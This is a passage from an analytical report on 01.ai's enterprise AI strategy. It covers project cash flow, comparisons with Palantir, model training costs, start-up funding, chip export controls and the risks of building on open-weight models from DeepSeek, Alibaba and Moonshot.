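| Cash from the client | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Cash after direct costs | 3 | 8 | 8 | 19 |

Both orders are worth the same, and both produce a gross profit of 3 million yuan in the first year. But on the custom project, the supplier spends 6 million yuan more than it receives that year and has to find the money elsewhere. The project still looks better at first because the supplier can record half of the order as revenue straight away. A company that wins many such orders at once can therefore run out of cash while reporting rapid growth.

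The last payment on the custom project is 9 million yuan, the same as the project's entire gross profit. If the client refuses to pay it, the supplier makes no gross profit on three years of work. In the same way, old unpaid bills like SenseTime's can wipe out profits that a company has already reported.

The table leaves out the cost of developing the product. If development cost 40 million yuan, the supplier needs four clients to recover it, because each one brings in 10 million yuan more gross profit than a custom project would. Recovering the cost also depends on clients staying, because one that cancels after the first year leaves the supplier with a gross profit of only 3 million yuan.

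Only half of 01.ai's 2025 orders became revenue, which Ermao takes as a sign that the company is repeating the dragons' mistakes. The example suggests that this ratio is a poor guide, because healthy two- or three-year subscriptions and orders signed near the end of the year would also leave much of the order value for later. A better guide would be how many engineer-hours 01.ai spends on its tenth client in an industry compared with its first, and how long clients take to pay.

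### Lee's replies

Lee thinks a company no longer has to choose between selling everyone the same product and doing costly custom work for each client. He told Song that turning a demonstration into a usable product may now take a day, a week, or a month or two, and that companies may come to need customisation to grow large.

He is right about the programming, which used to take up much of a project's budget and which AI now does very well. AI helps less with finding out who really makes decisions at a client, getting departments to share their records, or persuading the client to accept the result. According to 钛媒体's *李开复亮出“中国版Palantir”底牌*, Lee said at the July launch that the new products would greatly reduce the engineers' work but that building the map of a client's business would still take time. He expected installation to be easier at investment firms, which already keep good digital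 records, than at traditional manufacturers.

Lee also told Bloomberg, as 贝隆 reported, that 01.ai was held back by hiring rather than demand, because it could not quickly find enough people who could speak English, Arabic or other languages and fly to clients' sites. Software companies seldom have this problem to the same degree, because they can usually serve another customer without hiring anyone. Cheap customisation also helps 01.ai's competitors and its clients' own engineers, so over time it may lower prices as much as costs.

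Lee's argument that managers need much the same things in every industry is more promising, but 01.ai received its large orders before its management software went on sale. The contracts Lee mentioned in June were for local-government projects and work for particular industries, so they are little evidence of demand for management software. When a reporter at the launch asked for measured results from a client, Lee described a very large investment firm that was pleased with Investor AI's analysis of many deals in two fields. Its use in both fields is some sign that the software can be reused, at least within one firm.

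贝隆 thinks that every project adds to 01.ai's knowledge of an industry, making the next delivery faster and cheaper. This is plausible where projects are similar. Even the October publicity in Caijing treated this as unproven. It said the key to the company's long-term value was using one successful delivery to make the next more efficient.

Lee's third reply is that 01.ai works as a partner in "co-creation", not as a contractor. He told his staff that this can lead to recurring revenue and then to joint ventures in which the company shares the long-term gains. If software saves a farming group 100 million yuan a year, a part-owner of the venture may receive some of the savings every year instead of only a contractor's fee. This could make even heavily customised work worthwhile.

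A joint venture also brings new risks. 01.ai may have to put in money or labour before the venture earns anything, and it depends on a partner that may control both the data and the customers. Investors will look closely at any sales 01.ai makes to the venture, because accounting rules generally do not let it count its own share of the profit until the venture has used the goods or resold them. The ventures may eventually be worth a lot, but they will probably contribute little to the break-even Lee wants in 2027.

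Lee accepts that 01.ai will not grow as fast as companies that charge by the token. He told Bloomberg that it is "not a token factory" and that nobody should expect fiftyfold growth, though he expects orders to at least double each year for several years. In August he said that enterprise services grow more slowly but keep their clients longer, according to 金融界's *零一万物拟2027赴港IPO，李开复明确表态，满足条件就上市不追高估值* (2026). It is too early to check whether 01.ai keeps its clients longer, because it committed to serving organisations only in March 2025 and few of them can have renewed an annual contract more than once.

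### Could 01.ai sell without Lee?

At the product launch, someone asked Lee what would be left of 01.ai without him. He replied that he was very healthy and that his role was mainly to "knock on the door the first time" and look after key clients, which took little of his time. According to the technology site IT168, he added that his team could now win orders without him and that its share of orders was rising. He did not give a figure.

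This is hard to reconcile with how Lee describes his work elsewhere. In 企业家杂志's *放弃热门通用大模型，李开复 65 岁二次创业，道出 AI 行业真相* (2026), he said he put 105% of his energy into the company, and the magazine described him as seeing dozens of chief executives a week. 钛媒体 quoted him as saying he had always been willing to be at the front and would continue to be. Both accounts could be partly true, since he may spend most of his time on the few sales that bring in most of the money.

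Many companies depend on their founders for early sales, but that dependence need not last. Lee's reputation can persuade a client to try the software, but a client who renews after a year has seen whether it works. Lee told 钛媒体 that some of the hundreds of companies 01.ai had approached earlier were now becoming clients, and that the team usually manages these relationships without him. He thinks 01.ai's advantage no longer rests on his contacts and is turning into a whole system, as happened with Microsoft's Windows. A good test would be to count renewals and new clients whom Lee has never met. Ermao's criticism will remain reasonable until 01.ai publishes such figures, particularly as Lee is 65.

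### How Palantir became profitable

Palantir is the best evidence that heavily customised work can become a very profitable software business. Ermao describes a case that began in 2015, when Airbus wanted to build its A350 aircraft faster. The work involved factories in four countries, hundreds of teams and five million parts. Palantir combined separate records of production schedules, work teams, deliveries and defects, which helped Airbus speed up deliveries by 33%. The two companies later turned this work into Skywise, a platform that airlines also use.

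The financial change took much longer. Palantir's prospectus and annual reports give these figures:

| Year | Revenue | Gross margin | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $743 million | 67% | −$580 million |
| 2020 | $1,093 million | 68% | −$1,166 million |
| 2023 | $2,225 million | 81% | $210 million |
| 2025 | $4,475 million | 82% | $1,625 million |

Palantir's gross margin was already fairly high when it was losing a lot of money. One reason is that it often ran trial projects for possible customers at its own expense and recorded much of that work under sales and marketing, which gross margin leaves out. Palantir therefore also published a "contribution margin", which subtracts sales and marketing as well as direct costs but excludes share-based pay. This margin rose from 14% in 2018 to 21% in 2019 and 54% in 2020. Palantir had made its software much quicker to install and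 update, so its engineers could serve more customers. If 01.ai reports a high gross margin in its prospectus, investors will need to check where it recorded the cost of engineers who help to win clients.

The 2020 loss, by contrast, came from share-based pay. Palantir listed its shares that year and recorded about $1.27 billion in such pay, more than the entire loss. 01.ai's planned options are likely to have a similar effect on a smaller scale, so it could report a loss in the year it lists even if its operations break even.

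Song asked Lee what 01.ai could expect, given Palantir's difficult history. Lee disputed that it had been difficult. He thought Palantir had started too early, and that people had mistaken it for a systems integrator, a company that assembles other firms' technology, until AI proved its approach right. Lee is partly right, because language models have made Palantir's software more useful and easier to sell. But Palantir had already raised its contribution margin sharply by 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so better AI cannot explain the whole change.

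Palantir also had far more time and money. It took 20 years to make its first annual profit, in 2023, while Lee hopes for a break-even quarter about four years after founding 01.ai. Palantir's 2019 loss was more than 16 times 01.ai's 2025 revenue. Lee told 企业家杂志 that his main investors are Alibaba and his own firm, Sinovation Ventures, and that no other investor had asked to leave. He has not suggested that his investors would finance losses on Palantir's scale.

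01.ai starts with paid strategy consulting, so the client covers part of the cost of finding out what to build, whereas Palantir might have run a free trial. This also makes the first sale harder, because the client has to pay before seeing any working software.

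## What training a competitive model costs, and who can pay

Zhipu and MiniMax each spend more than twice their revenue on research, and 01.ai avoids most of that expense by not training models. The size of the saving is unclear because even Lee's estimates of the cost of training differ by a factor of up to a hundred. In October 2024 he said that pretraining Yi-Lightning cost just over $3 million. Three months later he said that the processors for very large models cost $200 million to $300 million a year.

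Both figures can be roughly right, because the $3 million paid for one successful training run, while the larger sum would pay to keep thousands of processors available all year for training runs, experiments and failed attempts. People also confuse both figures with the price of buying the processors.

| What the money pays for | Amount | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Yi-Lightning once | Just over $3 million | Later training, experiments, staff |
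| Training DeepSeek-V3 once | $5.6 million | Earlier research, experiments, staff |
| Renting 2,048 H800s for a year at $2 an hour | $36 million | Staff and data |
| Buying 2,000 H100s | $60 million | Buildings, networks, electricity |
| DeepSeek's operations for a year | About $140 million | Lee's estimate, with no breakdown |
| 5,000 to 10,000 processors for a year | $200 million to $300 million | Lee's estimate, with no breakdown |

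### One successful training run

DeepSeek's figure is the easiest to check. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million processor-hours for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each H800 processor, the total of 2.788 million hours costs $5.576 million. Pretraining took about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

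The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million hours from the size of the model and the amount of text. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. V3 used unusually little computing for its time. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million processor-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times as many as V3 and on faster H100s, and the model was no better.

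DeepSeek's engineers say the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries, because it is just GPU hours multiplied by an hourly rental price. The figure also leaves out the cost of training V2, in which DeepSeek had already tested the main parts of V3's design, and the R1-series model it used to improve V3's reasoning.

Lee gave less detail about Yi-Lightning. He said pretraining used 2,000 processors for a month and a half and cost just over $3 million, or 1% to 2% of what xAI had spent on Grok (TMTPost, 2024). That is about 2.2 million processor-hours at roughly $1.40 each. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, the same run would have cost $4.4 million, so the two companies' claims are consistent with each other.

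Lee's figure covers only pretraining. According to the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report*, 01.ai then fine-tuned the model on 1.6 million examples and had people rate its answers. The engineers had also run extensive experiments, which also used processor time, to find the best mix of pretraining text.

### A year of research

A laboratory doesn't know in advance which ideas will work, so its engineers normally test them on many smaller models before committing the whole cluster to a large one. The company pays for the failures as well. In November 2025, people were claiming that Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 Thinking for only $4.6 million. *Yang Zhilin Responds* (Deep News, 2025) reported that Yang, Moonshot's co-founder, called the figure unofficial and said that research and experiments made the true cost hard to work out.

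Renting DeepSeek's 2,048 processors for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million, enough for six training runs like V3's. DeepSeek's actual spending was probably higher. Lee's estimate of about $140 million a year is 25 times the cost of the V3 run.

Zhipu and MiniMax spend more than that. Their results for the first half of 2026 imply research spending of more than 1.9 billion yuan (about $270 million) at Zhipu and more than $230 million at MiniMax. Either amount is more than forty times the cost of the V3 run. Some of the money went to salaries and products other than language models, but a start-up that budgets only for the final training run will run out of money early.

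### Buying the processors

*Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs*, published by Tom's Hardware, compared Lee's $3 million with the price of the hardware. It put an H100 at about $30,000 and concluded that 2,000 of them would cost $6 million, but at that price they would cost $60 million.

A training run can cost $3 million even on a cluster that costs $60 million. If the processors last four years, a run of a month and a half uses up about 1/32 of their life, or $1.9 million. Electricity, networks and buildings account for much of the remaining $1.1 million. But a buyer has to pay the $60 million up front and then keep the machines busy for the other 46 months. Renting avoids this, if suitable processors are available.

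### Lee's estimate and 01.ai's revenue

01.ai's revenue grew two and a half times in 2025, to 250 million yuan, or about $35 million. Lee's figure of $200 million to $300 million for processors was about six to nine times that, so the company could not have covered it from sales.

Lee's estimate looks high, however. If the lower sum is for 5,000 processors and the higher for 10,000, he allowed $30,000 to $40,000 per processor per year, enough to buy a new H100 every year. He may have included staff and electricity, or faster processors that were scarce in China. At the rent DeepSeek assumed, a processor costs about $17,500 a year, so 5,000 to 10,000 of them would cost $88 million to $175 million. That is still two and a half to five times 01.ai's 2025 revenue.

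The number of processors matters more than their price. DeepSeek had just trained V3 on 2,048 processors, and renting a cluster of that size for a year would have cost 01.ai about as much as its 2025 revenue. The $250 million funding round that Lee was completing in 2024 could have paid the rent for almost seven years, if 01.ai had spent the money on nothing else. So 01.ai could probably have afforded to keep training moderate-sized models for some time, as Lee still planned to do in early January 2025. But it could not afford the much larger effort that he thought necessary to compete with the biggest companies.

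### Why cheaper training can make owning a model less profitable

DeepSeek's methods lowered the cost of training for everyone, including companies that give their models away. A start-up with its own model earns extra only while customers prefer that model to the free ones. If free models catch up sooner, this extra income can fall faster than the cost of training, so cheaper training may not help start-ups with little money.

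The condition for making a profit on a model can be written as

*p* × *n* × *t* > *C*

where *p* is the extra gross profit on a million tokens compared with selling access to a free model, *n* is the number of millions of tokens sold each month, *t* is the number of months until a free model is as good, and *C* is the full cost of the new model, including failed experiments. In this invented example, the cost halves but the company's lead shrinks from a year to two months:

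| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost of the model | $60 million | $30 million |
| Extra gross profit per month | $10 million | $10 million |
| Months before a free model is as good | 12 | 2 |
| Extra gross profit over that time | $120 million | $20 million |
| Profit or loss from training | $60 million | −$10 million |

The example is optimistic, because competition from a nearly equal free model would probably reduce the company's monthly profit as well. By contrast, a company that adapts free models pays nothing for pretraining in either case, and its products improve whenever the free models do.

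Training a model can still be profitable if the model is clearly better at something customers value, such as programming, and stays ahead long enough for the company to recover its costs. High sales also help by spreading the cost. The company also needs enough processors to serve those customers while its lead lasts. Moonshot had too few and had to turn away new users days after releasing Kimi K3. Alibaba is under less pressure to meet these conditions because a better model can also earn money through its shopping and cloud businesses.

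Zhipu does not yet meet them on its published accounts, but it is getting closer. In the first half of 2026 its gross profit was about 250 million yuan, about 13% of what it spent on research. By August its annualised revenue was $1.6 billion. At the 25% gross margin of its API, that would produce $400 million a year in gross profit, or up to three-quarters of its research spending if that spending continued at its first-half rate. Zhipu would still have to pay its sales and office staff, and its research budget will probably grow. Even so, a company whose gross profit can rise this quickly has good reason to keep training models.

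01.ai, by contrast, sells a small number of large projects, so it would have had few customers to spread the cost across. Even the $36 million cluster would have cost about half the value of all its 2025 orders. That expense would have been justified only if clients paid far more for a system built on 01.ai's own model, but many of them were asking for DeepSeek by name.

### Whether start-ups could raise enough money

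Lee thought investors would not support such spending for long. In the January 2025 LatePost interview that Wallstreetcn translated, he said that a company spending $500 million a year would immediately face hard questions, even if it had raised over $1 billion. The evidence at the time supported him. LatePost noted that ByteDance reportedly planned to put $7 billion into AI models that year, more than China's leading model start-ups had raised in total.

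In a November 2025 Bloomberg interview, which 凤凰网科技 carried, Lee still doubted that start-ups could raise even a tenth of what OpenAI could. He said Chinese venture capitalists were hesitant about language models and were investing in hardware, as was his own firm, Sinovation.

Seven months later DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first outside round, more than ByteDance's whole reported budget for 2025. The round valued DeepSeek at over $50 billion, and Gordon reported that it was soon seeking more money at a valuation of up to $71 billion. Commercial investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, accepted non-voting shares that they could not sell for five years, so they were evidently not asking the kind of questions Lee had predicted.

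StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) in a round that closed early in 2026. In July, Moonshot was close to completing a round that valued it at just over $30 billion, and according to Gordon, it planned to start raising more immediately afterwards. At that valuation, a company can raise $1 billion by selling only a few percent of its shares.

Lee's comparison with OpenAI fits some companies better than others. He told Bloomberg that OpenAI was spending about $40 billion a year, a tenth of which is $4 billion. StepFun's round was far below $4 billion, while DeepSeek's was well above it, although 20 billion yuan (almost $3 billion) came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Few start-ups have a founder who can invest that much, and DeepSeek also had the reputation it had earned with V3 and R1.

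Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders on much smaller budgets, so the comparison matters less than Lee assumed. Zhipu still lost about 1.9 billion yuan (some $270 million) in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax lost about $350 million. At those rates, each needs to raise more than half a billion dollars a year. Both listed in January and can sell more shares, but they still depend on investors' willingness to keep funding their losses.

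Lee's forecast about money was too pessimistic for the strongest start-ups, but it may still have been right for 01.ai. The large sums arrived a year or more after he had given up training, and they went to companies that had released impressive models since then. 01.ai would have had to pay for that year of research without knowing whether it would be able to raise money afterward.

### Whether returns to scale slowed

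Lee's other forecast was about the diminishing returns from larger training runs, which he noticed in autumn 2024. Anthropic has since published figures consistent with what he saw, but progress continued by other means and then sped up.

The figures come from Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the "pretraining loss" of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. A detailed account on a Chinese technology site, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), sets it beside Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks:

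| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Between June 2024 and February 2025, while Lee was changing his mind, the loss of Anthropic's Sonnet models did not improve. This does not prove that a bigger training run would have failed, because Anthropic may not have attempted one for these models. OpenAI released a model with a much lower loss, GPT-4.5. Before its release, Lee had told LatePost that it was better than its predecessors, but not by enough to justify the cost and delay.

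The Sonnet models still became much more capable over those eight months. Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which developers were using more and more. Similarly, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss as the older GPT-4o but scored 149 on Anthropic's index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. It also beat GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining but scored 137. LatePost's objection to Lee about reasoning models was therefore sound.

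Pretraining then started improving quickly again. According to 机器之心, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before. Capability also sped up, though by less. Anthropic's scores on the index rose by about 1.8 points a month between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, and by 2.5 a month between Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. Its unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, or 3.5 points a month. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, several months before Lee noticed a slowdown.

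Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms rather than larger training runs, so ten times the hardware may not now give ten times the result. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training. A run of that size would cost about $190 million at V3's cost per operation, so many of these models probably cost less than Lee's annual estimate for processors. The largest may have cost more, because "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out on the forum LessWrong under backslashN's post (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*.

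Better algorithms help a small company if it can copy them. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested training recipes and text collections that others had published between 2019 and 2025. In their tests, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Anyone could have used these improvements for free. However, Patel and Han worked with very small models, using less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train V3, and the gains may differ for large models.

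A company that wants to lead has to discover improvements before others publish them, which takes a lot of computing power even if the final training run does not. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Lee was wrong to expect progress to slow, but his view that leading is expensive still holds, though spending has shifted from the final run towards the research before it.

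### The supply of chips to China

A company with enough money may still be unable to get advanced chips. Lee named chip restrictions alongside weak funding when he explained his decision to LatePost, and DeepSeek's Liang has said that the bans on advanced chips were a problem for his company but money was not. The restrictions have changed several times since, and by early December 2026 both the US and Chinese governments were limiting supply.

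In January 2026 the United States relaxed its export rules and began considering applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a more powerful processor than the H800s that trained V3. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) counts Nvidia and AMD chips licensed between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as approved and not yet shipped.

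Beijing then held up the imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these licensed chips to China, but not why or for how long.

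Chinese companies have also rented American processors in other countries, and the US government is now restricting that too. In mid-November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees export controls, announced a rule on remote access (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify who is using their machines, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology*. Chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also face additional licensing requirements.

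These limits have not stopped Chinese start-ups from training good models. DeepSeek's engineers designed V3's training so that the H800s kept calculating while they exchanged data, which made up for much of the effect of the chip's slower connections. Zhipu has turned to Chinese chips but has still been short of computing power. Shortages usually favour companies that can order in bulk, build data centres abroad and wait for permits.

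To train large models again, 01.ai would therefore have to pay the rent in Lee's estimate and also find a supplier with thousands of suitable processors to spare. The most likely suppliers are cloud companies such as Alibaba, which need the same processors for their own models.

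## The risks of building on other companies' models

01.ai avoids the cost of training, but it depends on companies that have no known duty to keep supplying it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu publish models because it suits them, and any of them could stop. Lee acknowledged the dependence in his November 2025 Bloomberg interview. "We only care that open source moves forward," he said, according to the transcript 凤凰网科技 carried.

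### What the licences allow

A licence is the developer's permission to copy, change and use a model's weights. 01.ai's three main suppliers have mostly chosen standard software licences with few conditions.

| Supplier | Usual licence for its open models | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | MIT, since R1 in January 2025 | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
| Zhipu | MIT, including for GLM-5.2 | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
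| Alibaba | Apache 2.0 for most open Qwen models | Keep the notices and mark changed files |

Both licences let 01.ai fine-tune a model, install it on a client's machines and charge for the work, without paying the developer or publishing the changes. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls a model "fully open" only if it has a recognised open-source licence such as these. It calls other downloadable models "open weight", because their developers may attach their own conditions.

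A developer has little chance of withdrawing these rights from someone who already has the model. The copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is expressly perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence contains neither word, but a court would be unlikely to let a developer cancel it for a company that had built a product on the model and kept to the terms. Enforcement would also be difficult, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

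But a licence covers only the release it comes with. DeepSeek first published V3 under its own licence, which prohibited military use, and later switched to the MIT licence. Alibaba's licence for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission. Moonshot's K3 licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. None of these terms would have stopped 01.ai's ordinary projects, but 01.ai has to check the licence for every new model.

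The MIT and Apache licences also offer the model "as is". If it fails, or if somebody sues over the text used to train it, the developer owes 01.ai and its client nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, promise to defend many of their business customers against copyright claims.

### Keeping the old model and getting the next one

A company that builds on another company's model can suddenly lose access to it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), Anthropic switched them off worldwide because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable. 01.ai's own customers also lost access to a model, Yi-Lightning, when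 the company closed its API in September.

If DeepSeek never released another model, the systems 01.ai has already installed would still work, because they run on clients' own machines, where no outside company can switch them off. But 01.ai would later be at a disadvantage when bidding for new contracts against suppliers with better models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, offers a way to estimate how fast this would happen. He takes an open model's score on an index of many tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed. If no better open model appeared for another year, the gap would be about fifteen months.

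01.ai could not easily close such a gap itself, since most of its pretraining staff went to Alibaba. It could use a closed model instead, but it would have to pay the supplier, and clients who insist on keeping data in-house might refuse to use it.

### Alibaba's closed flagship and Moonshot's open one

On 4 November 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. Another Chinese developer, Alibaba, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November but kept its weights private (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Customers can use Qwen4-Max only through Alibaba's cloud and applications, including QwenWork, a product for office work.

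Alibaba has not given up open models. Its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, came out in August and was the first Max model with public weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on the Korean forum PyTorchKR. Alibaba therefore returned to its earlier practice when it kept Qwen4-Max closed. It also plans to release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models in stages, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

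Those smaller models may matter more to 01.ai than the flagship does. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as DeepSeek's V3, and few clients could run it on their own machines. It was also not clearly the best model available. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models complete tasks by typing computer commands, it scored 48.5 according to Stan, compared with 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. This time, 01.ai lost little that it could not get from Moonshot.

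The loss would be greater if Alibaba kept a clearly better model closed. It has a commercial reason to do so, because a client that wants the best Qwen model now has to buy it from Alibaba. Even Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own API on 23 October, twelve days before anyone could download it (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That delay hardly matters in an enterprise project that takes months, but Moonshot could make the next one longer.

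### Rules in China and the United States

A government could stop several suppliers from releasing open models at once. Webster argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing has the power to stop companies from publishing weights but has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. He thinks it has tolerated open releases because they spread Chinese technology, attract investors and researchers to start-ups, and compete with expensive American models. Developers also lack the chips to serve all their users themselves. He thinks a political threat from dissidents is unlikely to prompt a crackdown, and that a threat of cyberattacks is more likely to.

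Government officials had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu over about a month that summer to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Two of the report's sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that was milder than those talks suggested. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's notice, 商务部 (2026), excludes technology that developers have already open-sourced. In answers published by 凤凰网科技, a ministry spokesperson said new open-source releases of AI technology would receive automatic licences, more or less on filing. The ban would cover AI that writes malicious code, and the restrictions would cover AI that helps find software flaws,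 which fits Webster's guess about what worries Beijing.

The draft could affect 01.ai's foreign installations more than its supply of models. The spokesperson said that installing a restricted model on machines abroad would count as exporting technology, but selling access through an API, an app or online software would not. Zhipu and MiniMax could keep serving foreign customers from their own platforms, while 01.ai, which installs models on clients' premises, might need a licence. An unmodified copy of a public DeepSeek model should fall under the exclusion. It is less clear whether the exclusion would cover a version that 01.ai has fine-tuned, if the company has not published the weights.

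Training data could also make models difficult to export. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the rules would ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. The rules might therefore restrict an industry model that 01.ai had fine-tuned on a Chinese power company's records, even if they did not restrict a similar model fine-tuned for a Thai farming group.

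Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, including under contracts already under way. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek, so only its permission to license and install the technology there changed. The early approvals suggest that the ministries do not mean to stop open releases, at least for now.

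American rules are a smaller threat to 01.ai's supply of models, because Washington cannot order DeepSeek to keep its weights private. The Biden administration's January 2025 AI export rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. The United States can still slow Chinese developers by limiting their access to chips, and it could restrict American companies' use of Chinese models. 01.ai doesn't sell in the United States, so such a restriction would hurt the company mainly if other countries copied it.

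### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of the gap depend on which tests the researchers use.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model with the best public closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026, on an index of many tests | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
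| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

Choosing a model by its published scores is risky because results differ between public and private tests. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen, and a client's records are much more like a private test. The results may also differ because the private tests cover harder subjects. Either way, 01.ai has to try a model on the client's work before promising that it is only three months behind.

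Many of 01.ai's clients will also be further behind than these figures suggest, because they cannot afford the hardware to run the best open model and have to use a smaller one. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 3 terabytes at one byte per parameter, more than 20 of Nvidia's H200 processors can hold in memory. Webster notes that running the most capable open models at full capacity can require millions of dollars in hardware.

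The gap can be very small for office work. In October, 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 64.4 on OfficeQA Pro v2, in which a model finds figures in financial documents, checks them against one another and calculates an answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62.2. On GDPval-AA, a ranking based on realistic work tasks, K3.1 Pro had 1,846 points to Opus 5.5's 1,866. If those points work like chess ratings, K3.1 Pro would win about 47% of direct comparisons.

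Much of what Boss AI and Investor AI do resembles OfficeQA, and a better model cannot fully make up for missing or badly linked records. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models to automate repetitive work, such as back-office tasks. Once an open model is good enough for a task, a client gains more from running it cheaply than from replacing it with a slightly better one.

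The gap matters more when an agent has to work for a long time without help, such as when writing a large program or planning production for several factories. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the task about 82% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds only 67% of the time. A difference that a client would hardly notice in a single answer can therefore determine whether an agent is useful. Interconnects argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A company that wants to be first to automate such a task will have reason to look beyond 01.ai's usual suppliers.

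Made-up facts are a risk in both kinds of work. Moonshot tested K3.1 Pro with questions designed to provoke false statements and found that 8.3% of the model's individual claims were wrong, down from 23.4% for K3, according to 字母榜. Ordinary questions should produce fewer errors.

### When the supplier is also a competitor

Some of 01.ai's suppliers also sell to the same kinds of client. Zhipu has its own on-premises business, and Alibaba, which has invested in 01.ai and employs its former training staff, now sells AI for office work. Alibaba can also offer clients Qwen4-Max, which 01.ai cannot install.

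For now, however, Zhipu earns most of its money from its API, and Alibaba wants customers for its cloud. Neither has much reason to send engineers to a chicken shed for months to sell a model it can rent to thousands of customers online. They threaten 01.ai more by drawing clients away from on-premises installation, as Zhipu's API has begun to do.

Building on other companies' models does let 01.ai offer neutral advice. Alibaba's salespeople are unlikely to recommend DeepSeek, while 01.ai can recommend whichever model suits the client. That advice is worth less to a client that would be satisfied with any of the leading models.

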